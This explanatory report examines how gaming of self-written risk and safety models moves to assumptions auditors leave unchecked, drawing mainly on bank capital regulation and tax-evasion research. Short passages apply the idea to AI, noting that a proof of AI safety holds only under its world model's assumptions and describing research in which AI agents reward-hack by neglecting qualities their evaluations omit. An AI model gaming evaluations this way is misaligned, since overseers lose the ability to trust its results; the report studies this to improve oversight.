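# How gaming of risk and safety models moves to the assumptions auditors do not check

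## What is an assumption class, and what does it mean for gaming to move?

Many safety and solvency rules depend on a model that the regulated party writes itself. A large bank uses its own statistics to estimate how much it could lose on its trades, and the estimate helps set its capital requirement, the cushion it must hold against losses. Some AI researchers want advanced AI systems to come with mathematical safety proofs, which would also depend on somebody's model of the world. Whoever writes such a model must usually choose among several defensible assumptions, and often gains from choosing ones that make the risk look smaller. Regulators respond by testing particular kinds of assumption, and the question is whether those tests reduce the understatement of risk or move it to the kinds that nobody tests.

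In October 2012 the investment bank Morgan Stanley announced a new way of calculating its value at risk, which Morgan Stanley (2012) defined as the one-day trading loss it would not expect to exceed on more than five days in a hundred. The new method gave more weight to recent markets. A New York Times article, *When Wall Street Firms Change Risk Models* (2012), put the estimate for the bank's bond traders at $53 million under the new method and $76 million under the old, because the 2008 crisis and the two turbulent years after it now counted for less. (The bank's own release shows a fall from $76 million to $63 million for all trading, but that compares two quarters under the new method, not the new method with the old.) The bank's finance chief spoke of a "modest benefit" to a capital ratio. Regulators had approved the model, the bank was adapting to new international rules, and the article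 gives no evidence that the bank changed the method to get a lower number.

An example with invented figures shows how such a drop can happen. Suppose a bank takes the last 1,000 trading days, about four years, and calculates what its present portfolio would have lost on each. One of those years was a crisis, with 50 days of losses above $80 million, and the other three had no day that bad. Fifty days in 1,000 is 5%, so the value at risk is $80 million. If the bank drops the crisis year, the value at risk falls to $50 million, because losses exceeded that amount on only 5% of days in the calm years. The portfolio is the same in both calculations. European Union rules of the time, *Annex V Use of Internal Models to Calculate Capital Requirements* (2011), generally required at least one year of data and let the bank decide how much more to use.

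A bank that picks the calmer window of price data uses only true prices, so an auditor who objects has to argue that a different window would have been better. If the bank had instead deleted the crisis losses from its records, an investigator could prove it had falsified data by finding the true records.

### Authors, auditors and seven kinds of choice

The author is the bank, carmaker or AI system that writes the model under audit. The auditor is whoever examines that model on behalf of the public or a user, and may be a government supervisor. Regulators use the term "internal model" for a bank's own risk model that a supervisor has approved for calculating the bank's required capital.

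Gaming means choosing permitted assumptions because they improve the reported result, without a matching improvement in the thing being reported on. An author who picks a flattering assumption in good faith is not gaming. A bank that sells its riskiest bonds also reports a lower risk figure, but it is not gaming either, because it meets the requirement by actually carrying less risk.

An assumption class is a kind of modeling choice. Seven of them cover most of what follows.

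- Parameter values: a bank puts a borrower's chance of default at 1% a year when 1.5% would fit the evidence equally well.
- The shape of the equation: to get a ten-day loss, a bank can estimate it directly or multiply the one-day loss by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The two routes give different answers, and which one flatters the bank depends on the markets.
- Dependence between events: two borrowers each have a 2% chance of default. If their fortunes are unrelated, both default in one case out of 2,500. If both live off the same factory, it could be nearly one in 50.
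- The data window: the choice of years in the example above.
- The time horizon: a bank assumes that it could sell a bond within one month, and so counts one month of possible losses where a more cautious bank counts three.
- Definitions: a lender that counts a loan as in default after 180 days without payment reports fewer defaults than one that starts counting at 90.
- What the model leaves out: some countries let banks exclude government bonds from one of their credit-risk models.

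Choices like these can change a result substantially. The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that sets international bank standards, gave 17 banks the same imaginary portfolios and compared their answers for its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). On the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the implied capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the mean. The Committee traced the vast majority of the variation to modeling choices that its standards allow. When it recalculated value at risk using the same data length, scaling and percentile method for every bank, the spread fell by only about a third. The rest came from differences in the profit-and-loss histories that the banks had constructed for the portfolios.

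The exercise measures how much room an author would have to game a model. It does not show that any bank did so. The Committee did not judge whether any bank's choices were right, and it wants some diversity, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modeled risk alike.

### Why a correct proof does not help

Mathematics may not remove that room for gaming. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof, or a comparable assurance that others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

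The verifier shows only that the system stays within the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. A proof checker would catch an error in the reasoning, but not an overly generous assumption about the world, because the proof would still be valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain redundancy with the example of two sensors on a self-driving car. If each fails at most once in *n* times and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² times. Suppose each sensor misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters and the specification tolerates one joint miss in 100,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss once in a million encounters, and the car passes. But if fog causes a tenth of each sensor's misses and blinds both at once, joint misses happen at least once in 10,000 encounters, ten times the limit. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion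 is false because the verifier took independence as given.

The time horizon works similarly. In another of the paper's examples, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system provably meets its specification over *n* steps. The real-world probability of meeting it is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. An author who may choose the horizon can report the better figure, and someone also has to estimate ε.

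Omissions from the world model are even harder to detect, because a verifier that works inside the model cannot detect an effect the model leaves out. The definition of a guaranteed-safe system requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

The paper acknowledges this dependence. It warns that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and says the model, which may itself come from an AI system, should be open to audit. It answers critics by arguing that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is an advantage over assumptions hidden in training data. But the guarantee is then only as good as the audit of those assumptions, which puts the auditor of an AI system in much the same position as a bank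 supervisor.

### Displacement and its look-alikes

A check is a standard test that an auditor applies to one assumption class. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee introduced a check on the data window by requiring banks to calculate an additional, "stressed" value at risk from a one-year period of significant losses. The current rulebook, published by the Bank for International Settlements, is stricter. For its stressed measure, a bank must find the 12 months in which its portfolio would have lost the most, searching back at least to 2007. The bank therefore cannot choose a calm period for this part of the calculation, but the rulebook's text on internal models leaves it discretion over correlations within each broad class of risk.

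Suppose a bank uses a calm data window and gets a capital requirement of $500 million. A check on the window raises the requirement to $600 million. The bank then revisits its correlations and finds a defensible set it had not looked for before, which lowers the requirement to $560 million for the same portfolio. This is displacement, a rise in gaming in one assumption class caused by a check on another. The displacement ratio measures its size by dividing the gain recovered through unchecked choices by the gain lost to the check. Here it is 40 divided by 100, or 0.4.

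Several other things can happen after a check that a casual observer could mistake for displacement. The gaming may stop, with the bank either accepting the $600 million or selling some bonds to bring it down. The ratio is zero in both cases. If the bank sells bonds, its reported figure may fall again after the check, but its risk has fallen too.

A gap between model and reality can also widen without anyone intending it. If prices that used to move separately begin to fall together, last year's correlation estimates will understate risk. The Basel Committee saw something similar when it repeated part of an earlier exercise. Banks' results for equity and commodity portfolios had typically spread further apart, and the Committee suggested more volatile markets as a possible reason. If a new check had been introduced that year, people could easily have mistaken the wider spread for its effect.

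Gaming that seems new may also be old gaming that has only now become visible. Perhaps the bank's correlations made its risk look too low all along, and the supervisor paid them no attention while the data window was the larger problem. Once the window is fixed, the supervisor looks further and finds gaming that predates the check.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know what the unchecked class looked like before and after the check, and needs some reason to think the check caused the change. The obvious way to find out is to compare against similar authors whom the check did not reach. A scandal that surfaces the year after a reform is weak evidence by itself.

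### Where the idea comes from, and how much it claims

The idea that gaming moves comes from banking economics. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, explained two decades of change in American deposit-taking institutions through a cycle he called the regulatory dialectic. A rule imposes a burden, the regulated firms find a way around it, and the regulator writes a new rule, which firms again try to get around. Kane hypothesized that bank managers adapt faster on average than the agencies that supervise them, so rapid change can overwhelm traditional regulation. Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, distinguished avoidance, which follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, from outright evasion. Gaming, as this report uses the term, is a form of avoidance and excludes evasion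 such as deleting the crisis losses.

Charles Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that regulation that effectively constrains firms puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside its boundary, so business moves outward. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* illustrates this with cases. In the early 1970s, much British property lending went through "fringe banks" beyond the official controls. When the property market collapsed in 1973, the fringe banks failed too. The Bank of England organized a rescue of the better ones, and the 1979 Banking Act extended the boundary to cover all banks.

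Kane and Goodhart were mostly describing business that moves between firms, products and countries. In the displacement defined above, the business stays where it is and only an assumption inside a model changes. The incentive looks the same, because constraining one option makes its close substitutes more attractive, but applying their argument about lending to modeling is an analogy and needs its own evidence.

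The idea also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that whatever checks an auditor adopts, an author with enough to gain will find an assumption class outside them and move the gaming there. Kane leans this way when he writes that the dialectic "has no stationary equilibrium", though even he thinks that more openness can limit the damage. The weak version is that checks often displace some of the gaming. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* is closer to this. It holds that any new regulation will bring new boundary problems, but that this doesn't make regulation a waste of time, because sensible design can make those problems smaller. It suggests, among other things, drawing the boundary where little business is likely to cross it.

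A single regime shown to have escaped the pattern would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. Under the weak claim, a check that displaces some gaming can still be worth having. The imaginary bank with a displacement ratio of 0.4 recovered $40 million of its advantage, but it now holds $60 million more capital than before.

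## Why would a check on one assumption move the gaming and not end it?

A bank that games its risk model will probably start with the assumption that is easiest to distort. A check makes that assumption harder to distort, but the bank still wants a low capital requirement, and its other assumptions are as easy to distort as before. If distorting the next-easiest assumption is still easier than actually reducing the bank's risk, the gaming moves to that assumption.

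Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) express this reasoning mathematically in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. They study people who game a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects applicants by their score. In one example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant whose score is too low can raise it honestly, by earning the credential or a higher income, or can fake the income or the assets. The lender decides how often to verify each feature and, up to a legal limit, how harshly to punish an applicant it catches faking.

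### The price of each route

For an applicant who is thinking of faking feature *j*, the price is

g₀cⱼ / wⱼ + pⱼΔ

Here g₀ is how many points the applicant falls short by, and wⱼ is how many points one unit of the feature earns, so the applicant has to fake g₀/wⱼ units. Each unit costs cⱼ to fake. The second half of the formula is the risk, where pⱼ is the probability that the lender detects a fake on this feature, and Δ is how much better off the applicant is getting the loan than getting caught, which includes both the lost loan and any penalty.

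The applicant takes the route with the lowest total cost, honest or not. In the paper's running example, earning the credential costs 0.6, faking income costs 0.3, faking assets costs 0.2, and Δ is 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes of either kind, the total cost of faking is 0.4 for income and 0.3 for assets, so the applicant fakes the assets. If the lender detects 40%, those totals rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.

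Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use the word "rent" for what faking a feature would save if nobody checked it. For assets the rent is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Faking a feature stops being worthwhile once pⱼΔ is at least as large as its rent. (If honest improvement would cost more than the loan is worth, the applicant weighs faking against giving up, and a strict enough check then drives the applicant away without making anyone more creditworthy.)

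By analogy, the applicant is the modeler, the features are classes of assumptions and the lender is the auditor of a risk model. The analogy is imperfect because faking assets is fraud, while gaming uses only permitted assumptions. "Detection" therefore means that the auditor notices the choice and wins the argument about it, and the consequence may be only an order to change the number. Both pⱼ and Δ are therefore likely to be smaller for gaming than for fraud. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model also assumes that applicants know the detection rates in advance, and its simple price formula requires costs that rise in proportion to the amount of faking. They support the model with proofs and simulations, not with data on real applicants.

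### Three checks and a fourth route

Suppose a bank can lower its capital requirement to the level it wants by gaming any one of three classes of assumptions. Gaming its default rates costs 0.2, gaming its loss sizes (how much it expects to lose on each loan that defaults) costs 0.3, and gaming the dependence between defaults costs 0.5. The bank could instead lower the requirement honestly by selling some of the risky loans, which costs 0.6. The bank loses 2 if the auditor catches it gaming, so a check that detects 30% of gaming in a class adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the expected cost of gaming that class.

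| Classes under a 30% check | Default rates | Loss sizes | Dependence | Honest alternative | The bank chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Default rates |
| Default rates | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Loss sizes |
| Default rates and loss sizes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Dependence |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Honest alternative |

The bank reports the same low requirement after the first and second checks as it did before them, so the displacement ratio, measured by the reported figure, is 1 both times. The third check brings the ratio to zero. The first two checks hurt the bank by reducing what it saves by gaming instead of reporting honestly, from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, but the public doesn't benefit until the third. An evaluator who looked at the results after the second check would conclude that checks on assumptions don't work, and an auditor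 who checked the dependence assumption first would have seen no effect at all.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti make the same point about applicants who can fake several features: deterrence pays off only if "all of its escape routes are priced out at once". A check on one route is therefore worth more when the auditor also covers the others. (They also prove that choosing which routes to cover on a fixed inspection budget is computationally hard when there are many routes and applicants differ in which ones they can use.)

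The 30% check rates are higher than necessary. Dividing each rent by 2 gives the lowest check rates that work: 0.2 for default rates, 0.15 for loss sizes and 0.05 for dependence. At those rates, gaming any of the three costs exactly 0.6, which leaves the bank nothing to gain, and the model assumes it then won't game. The three check rates add up to 0.4. If the auditor put all of that into checking default rates, gaming them would cost 1.0 and the bank would move to loss sizes.

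Checking more than necessary also does harm, because auditors sometimes wrongly accuse honest people. In a version of the model with one fakeable feature and some false alarms, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the lender's decisions are most accurate at the lowest detection rate that deters faking. Audits beyond that rate deter nobody and wrongly flag honest applicants. I expect false alarms to be more common with modeling assumptions, since a low default rate chosen in good faith looks just like one chosen to get a particular result.

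The size of the loss matters as much as the detection rate. If the bank loses 4 when caught, half the detection rate is enough to stop it from gaming default rates. If it loses only 0.3, because the auditor just tells it to redo the calculation, even certain detection raises the total loss from gaming them to only 0.5, so the bank continues.

Suppose there is a fourth class that the auditor has not listed, such as a type of risk that the model leaves out, and it costs 0.55. Gaming resumes, because nobody checks that class and its cost stays below 0.6. A detection rate of 2.5% would be enough to stop it, if the auditor knew where to look. A harsher penalty would not help, because the bank multiplies it by a detection probability of zero. A cheaper honest alternative would help even if the auditor never learned that the fourth class existed. For example, the bank would sell the loans if selling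 them cost 0.54.

The strong version of the displacement claim requires that gaming some class of unchecked assumptions always costs less than reporting honestly. The pricing rule can't show whether this is true, because it takes the available ways of gaming the model and their costs as given.

### The older account: effort follows measurement

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a related shift in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Their example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. If a teacher has limited attention, a bonus for test scores means the teacher gives up pay for every hour spent on untested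 teaching.

How much attention the teacher shifts depends on how work on one task affects the difficulty of the other. The employer should offer a smaller bonus for the measured task when more work on one makes the other harder (the tasks are substitutes), and a larger bonus when it makes the other easier (they are complements). Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, they prove that the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

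The teacher's effort moves toward what the employer measures, and the harm is neglect of everything else, whereas in the audit model the bank's gaming moves away from what the auditor checks. The teacher also faces no penalty and has no honest alternative at a fixed price, so there is no threshold at which the problem stops. Holmstrom and Milgrom do mention manipulated accounts, and say an employer should then weigh the waste from manipulation against the benefit of stronger incentives. Applied to banks, their reasoning favors weakening the reward, because a bank whose capital requirement depended less on its own model would have less reason to game any part of it.

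In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the 1991 result to AI agents. They assume that an agent has a fixed computation budget and responds partly to its evaluation score and partly to what its designers want. They prove that such an agent puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation does not cover. Their set-up also implies that if the designers extend the evaluation to one more quality, the agent puts more effort into that quality and, because its budget is fixed, less into the others.

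Wang and Huang also argue that evaluators fall behind because the number of things to check grows faster than the number of tools. An agent can go wrong in how it uses each tool and in how it combines any two. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 things to evaluate and twenty give 210. Evaluators who add checks only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share. This argument assumes that each combination needs its own check, but a test of the finished work might cover many combinations at once.

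### When all, some or none of it moves

A check on one class of assumptions moves gaming to another only if something links the two. In the worked example, the bank's target links them, because the bank needs a certain reduction and doesn't care which assumption supplies it. If a bank has no target and already distorts every assumption as far as it dares, a check on its default rates removes the gain from those rates but doesn't lead it to distort the others more.

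*Tax Me if You Can* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2014) analyzes firms that can lower their tax by understating revenue or overstating costs, and gives an exact condition under which a check on revenue moves all of the misreporting to costs. Suppose a firm has $1,000 of revenue and $600 of costs but reports only $700 of revenue, so its profit appears to be $100 instead of $400. If the tax office then learns the true revenue from the firm's customers, the firm can report $1,000 of revenue and $900 of costs, and its reported profit is still $100. If the chance of detection and the penalty are the same for any combination of revenue and costs that gives the same reported profit, the firm is exactly as well off as before, and the new information raises no tax.

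Information from suppliers doesn't necessarily stop a firm from overstating its costs. It can prove that the firm had at least $600 of costs, but if some suppliers don't report, it can't prove that the firm had no more. A bank supervisor would be in the same position if they could verify only one assumption and reacted only to the final capital figure.

The condition fails as soon as the auditor treats the two sides differently. In Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, the tax office is more suspicious of firms with low profit relative to revenue. The firm in the example used to report a profit rate of 14%, and after the correction it would report 10%, which makes an audit likelier. It may therefore decide to declare somewhat more profit, and displacement is then partial. But the model also allows the opposite result. Depending on how detection risk changes with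 the profit rate, a firm may add more in false costs than it had to add in revenue. (In Ecuador, the firms that amended their returns added 96 cents of costs per dollar of revenue.)

Displacement is also partial because an author can push each class of assumption only so far. A bank can defend a slightly low default rate, but not one far below the evidence. Suppose a check on default rates raises a bank's capital requirement by $100 million, and the most favorable assumptions it could defend elsewhere would save $30 million through loss sizes and $25 million through dependence. The displacement ratio is then at most 0.55, and the bank has to cover at least $45 million with real capital or real reductions in risk.

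When gaming is partly displaced across an industry, it can be fully displaced at some banks and not at all at others. If 60 of 100 equal banks have a second way to game the model that costs less than honest reporting and 40 do not, the industry's displacement ratio is 0.6, but each bank's ratio is either 1 or 0. Banks may also differ in how much they lose when the auditor catches them. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the applicants with the most to lose stop faking under a uniform detection rate, and the rest continue.

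Switching to a different assumption can be expensive. A bank that has always gamed its default rates may need new software, staff and approval before it can game its correlations. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, models a similar choice for importers who evade customs duty. Their evasion is fraud, not gaming, but the choice between methods has the same structure. Each method has a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company, and a variable cost that rises with the square of the share of goods smuggled. An importer switches only if the duty at stake is large enough to repay the extra fixed cost.

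In an invented example, an importer owes $100,000 in duty and can smuggle its goods by two methods. The usual method costs $100,000 times the square of the share smuggled. The second costs $80,000 times the square of the share, plus a fixed $10,000. The importer does best by smuggling half its goods the usual way, for a net gain of $25,000, compared with at most $21,250 from the second method. A crackdown then doubles the cost of the usual method, which cuts the best net gain from it to $12,500. The importer switches to the second method and now smuggles 62.5% of its goods, because that method's variable cost is lower than the usual method's was before the crackdown.

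So enforcement has increased smuggling. If the importer had kept using the old method, the crackdown would have cut the duty it evades from $50,000 to $25,000. By switching, it evades $62,500, a displacement ratio of 1.5. An importer who owes only $40,000 would not switch, because it would lose money on the second method, so the crackdown cuts the share it smuggles from 20% to 10%. With these costs, importers switch only if they owe more than about $73,000 in duty. If the same holds for risk models, displacement should be concentrated among the authors with the most at stake, who are also the ones supervisors worry about most.

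A check can also expose several classes at once. If a 20% detection rate applied to the bank's model as a whole, it would add 0.4 to the price of every class, including the unlisted one, and all four routes would cost at least as much as honesty. The effect is similar if a supervisor who finds one slanted assumption then examines the rest. The classes might also be complements, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, for example if the bank needs the same compliant modeling team to bend any of them. A check that breaks up the team would then reduce gaming in classes it never examined.

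Finally, gaming does not move to another assumption if the honest alternative is cheap enough. Suppose selling the loans cost 0.25. Without a check, the bank would still game its default rates, at a cost of 0.2. Once auditors checked those, it would sell the loans, because gaming loss sizes would cost 0.3. Whether a check moves the gaming therefore depends partly on things that have little to do with auditing, such as how easily a bank can sell a loan or how much a cleaner engine costs.

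Because these forces act together, theory often can't predict even the direction of the effect. Martinez-Vazquez and Rider (2005), in *Multiple Modes of Tax Evasion*, show that when taxpayers have several ways to evade, a higher chance of detection in one mode can raise or lower compliance in that mode, and can also raise or lower it in the others. Their estimates from American tax data are consistent with partial displacement, where some of the evasion prevented in one mode moves to another.

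### Many small distortions

So far, the chance of detection has depended on which class the author games, not on how much. The bank in the example therefore always picks a single class, because using a second one would only add another chance of getting caught. Real auditors are more likely to notice a large distortion than a small one, which can make it better for the bank to spread smaller distortions across several classes.

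Ebrahimi and Franceschetti work out a case in which the chance of detection rises with the square of the distortion. Suppose two classes each cost 0.2 to game, the honest alternative costs 0.6 and getting caught costs 2, as before. If the bank puts the whole distortion into one class, the auditor detects it 40% of the time, so the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 and the bank prefers honesty. If it puts half into each class, the auditor detects each half 10% of the time, and the chance of detecting at least one is 19%. The expected cost is then 0.2 + 0.38 = 0.58, so the bank prefers gaming.

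The result depends on the auditor being disproportionately bad at spotting small distortions. If the chance of detection were proportional to size, each half-sized distortion would have a 20% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one would be 36%. The price would then be 0.92, so the bank would stay honest. If auditors caught each half-sized distortion 30% of the time, the combined chance would rise to 51%, and splitting the distortion would be worse for the bank than concentrating it.

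Spreading the distortion also has a limit. With four classes, at least one must carry a quarter or more of the total, so an auditor who can reliably spot distortions of that size still deters the bank. This deterrent weakens as the number of classes grows, and a large risk model contains many choices. If a bank tilts seven assumptions so that each lowers its reported risk by 5%, and the effects multiply, the reported risk falls by about 30%. An auditor who allows each assumption a 10% margin of error would approve all seven.

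## What did banks do when supervisors tightened the checks on their risk models?

Banks are a good place to look for displacement because large banks have run their own risk models for decades and some regulators keep records of individual loans and securities. German records show that large banks understated the risk of default once their own estimates affected how much capital they needed. American records show that the largest banks bought riskier securities after regulators adopted a rule that does not use risk estimates. There is much less evidence on whether banks distort one assumption more because supervisors have started to check another.

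### How a bank's estimates set its capital

The first Basel agreement, of 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to a flat 8% of an ordinary company loan, or €8 million on a loan of €100 million. Critics soon pointed out that this rewarded banks for lending to riskier companies, which paid more interest even though their loans required no more capital.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use internal models instead. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, the share of the loan it would then lose (the "loss given default"), and the amount the borrower would owe at that point (the exposure). The regulator fixes the formula that turns these estimates into a requirement:

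required capital = 8% × exposure × risk weight

The risk weight rises with the default probability, the loss given default and the remaining life of the loan. Regulators set the formula's assumption about how closely borrowers' defaults move together, so a bank cannot game that assumption.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) work through the median loan in their German data, whose borrower has a reported default probability of 0.38%. The formula gives a risk weight of 65%, so a bank must hold about €5.2 million of capital against an unsecured loan of €100 million. If the true probability were 0.54%, reporting it accurately would raise the requirement to about €6.1 million. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so understating a low probability saves more capital than understating a high one by the same amount.

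The loss given default has an even stronger effect, because the risk weight is proportional to it. Halving the estimated loss halves the capital requirement, whereas halving this borrower's default probability to 0.19% would cut it by only about 30%. In the foundation version of Basel II, the bank estimates only the default probability, and the regulator supplies standard values for everything else, including a loss given default of 45%. In the advanced version, the bank estimates all of these values itself.

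### What German banks reported

Behn and colleagues took advantage of the way Germany phased in the new rules. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, only 45, mostly very large, applied to use models. Supervisors approved those models one portfolio at a time, over up to five years, and the old charge applied to portfolios still waiting for approval. But to win approval, the banks had to report default probabilities for the waiting portfolios too. Each bank therefore produced the same kind of estimate for both sets of loans, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital.

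The cleanest comparison comes from companies that borrowed from two of these banks when the model already set the capital requirement for one loan but not yet for the other. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar. In the same year, however, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. Correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement on the median loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

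The averages for all loans at the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 point the same way:

| | Estimates affected capital | Estimates did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated that banks underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. This is a large gap relative to the reported default probability, which is about 1% or less for most company loans. In the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest, the average reported probability was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. The banks held €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but the actual default rate would have required €6.10. In the quarter of loans they rated riskiest,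 the actual default rate was only about 1.2 times the reported figure.

Using actual default rates throughout would have raised the banks' requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76% of what they held against the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of that came from the supposedly safest quarter. This is a rough calculation over five years that included a recession, but the underprediction appeared in the recovery too.

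The banks with the most to gain from understating risk understated it the most. For the same company in the same year, banks with thinner capital reported lower default probabilities, and so did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The 45 banks also expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept the old charge. Smaller banks did not make enough loans to justify the cost of a modeling system, so a reform meant to match capital to risk also gave the largest lenders an advantage.

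Honest error could explain some of the banks' low risk estimates, but interest rates suggest it does not explain all of them. If five banks honestly estimate a company's risk and make different errors, the most optimistic one offers the best terms and gets the business. The loan register then fills with estimates that are too low, even though no bank deliberately lowered its estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse. A bank that believed its own low estimate should have charged less, but the banks charged more on loans under the model, even to the same company in the same year. However, the researchers could work out interest rates for only about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan observations. They do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they accept that some of the bias may have been unconscious.

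Supervisors approved only models that a bank had used internally for at least three years, and banks had to compare their estimates with actual defaults every year. But supervisors reviewed hundreds of models one at a time, did not see the interest rates, and needed years of data before they could tell a shortfall in predicted defaults from bad luck.

Banks understated risk most where supervisors would have had the most trouble seeing it. When an existing loan moved under the model, its estimated default probability did not drop, and a systematic drop would have attracted attention. The bias appeared in new loans. By 2010, estimates for model-based loans granted in the year after the reform had underpredicted defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for those granted in the year before. There was no such difference for loans still under the old charge. The understatement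 was also weaker for the very few companies with a public credit rating, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's figure.

This fits the pricing rule in the previous section, but it covers only where banks gamed under a given set of checks, so we can't tell from it whether the gaming moves when the checks change.

### When the regulator fixes one of the estimates

Researchers can compare banks on the foundation and advanced versions of Basel II, which face different checks. The regulator sets the loss given default for banks on the foundation version, so they cannot distort it. Banks on the advanced version can distort either the loss given default or their default probabilities. If gaming moves between parameters, foundation banks should distort their default probabilities more than advanced banks do.

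The German data showed this pattern in each year from 2010 to 2012, with default probabilities further below actual defaults on foundation loans than on advanced loans. The two were similar in 2009, and in 2008 the gap was larger on advanced loans. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks free to choose may prefer to understate losses rather than default probabilities, since a supervisor might spot a wrong default probability more easily. That seems plausible, because a default has a date, but a bank may need many years to find out how much it lost on the loan.

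The same comparison also suggests that fixing the loss estimate helped somewhat. Advanced loans had lower risk weights than foundation loans, although actual losses on them were higher. If the difference reflects gaming, foundation banks recovered through default probabilities only part of the advantage they lost when the regulator set the loss estimate. The displacement ratio would then be between zero and one.

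This evidence is thin, however. It compares averages for about 100,000 foundation loans and 132,000 advanced ones, and banks chose which version to adopt. Larger banks tended to choose the advanced version, and the borrowers on advanced loans defaulted more often. When Behn and colleagues controlled fully for differences between banks and companies, the estimates tended to lose statistical significance. The comparison also does not follow any bank that had been estimating its losses and then had to stop.

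Another result in the study could reflect the same substitution. Among the 45 banks, larger ones understated default probabilities less than smaller ones did. Behn and colleagues say one possible reason is that large banks can lower their capital requirements through other credit parameters or their market-risk models, but they did not test this.

### The European Central Bank's review

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a review of banks' internal risk models, the biggest project its supervisors had undertaken. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports that 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks found more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them severe. The ECB restricted the use of many models or required more cautious figures. Together with model changes it approved during the review, this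 raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (their exposures multiplied by risk weights) by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total for the models under review. At the basic 8% capital requirement, that increase corresponds to about €22 billion of capital.

Not all of that €22 billion was a gain from gaming. Some deficiencies arose because national supervisors had understood the rules differently before the ECB took over, or because nobody had explained clearly what the rules required. Banks could also have made many of the errors in good faith.

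In models for households and small businesses, 95% of the investigations that covered loss estimates found at least one severe deficiency in them, compared with 67% for default probabilities. Banks could have shifted their gaming to loss estimates after years of attention to default probabilities, but the difference could also arise because losses are harder to estimate. For loans to larger companies and to other banks, some lenders had so few relevant defaults that they based their loss estimates on something other than their own realized losses. The ECB's review also recorded the state of the models at only one time, so it can't show whether loss estimates had been getting worse.

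It would be more informative to know whether risk estimates fell after the review in the models the ECB had not examined. The ECB had examined only the most important credit models at each bank, and banks that lost €275 billion of relief had a reason to look for it in the others. A researcher with access to supervisory data could make the comparison, but it would be imperfect because the ECB chose the models by importance and not at random.

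ECB investigators were more likely to tell a bank to change what it was doing where the rules prescribe a method, as they do for calculating a default rate. Where the rules leave the method to the bank, investigators often told it to document, analyze or justify its approach better. A bank that has to write a better justification for an assumption that makes its risk look low may still keep the assumption. The ECB's remedies may therefore have discouraged gaming least where banks had the most freedom. The ECB did act at once, though, when it found that a breach of the rules had lowered a bank's capital requirement.

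The review was close to what the pricing rule recommends in one respect, because investigators examined default probabilities, losses, data quality and internal controls in the same project. This makes several ways of gaming the models harder at once. It may also be why the review provides so little evidence about displacement, which is easiest to see when a supervisor tightens one check and leaves the others alone.

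### Floors under the estimates and under the result

The Basel Committee also changed the rules. Its final Basel III package, agreed in 2017, sets a higher minimum for default probabilities, tells banks in more detail how to estimate their parameters, and stops them from modeling loss given default for some types of loan where defaults are rare.

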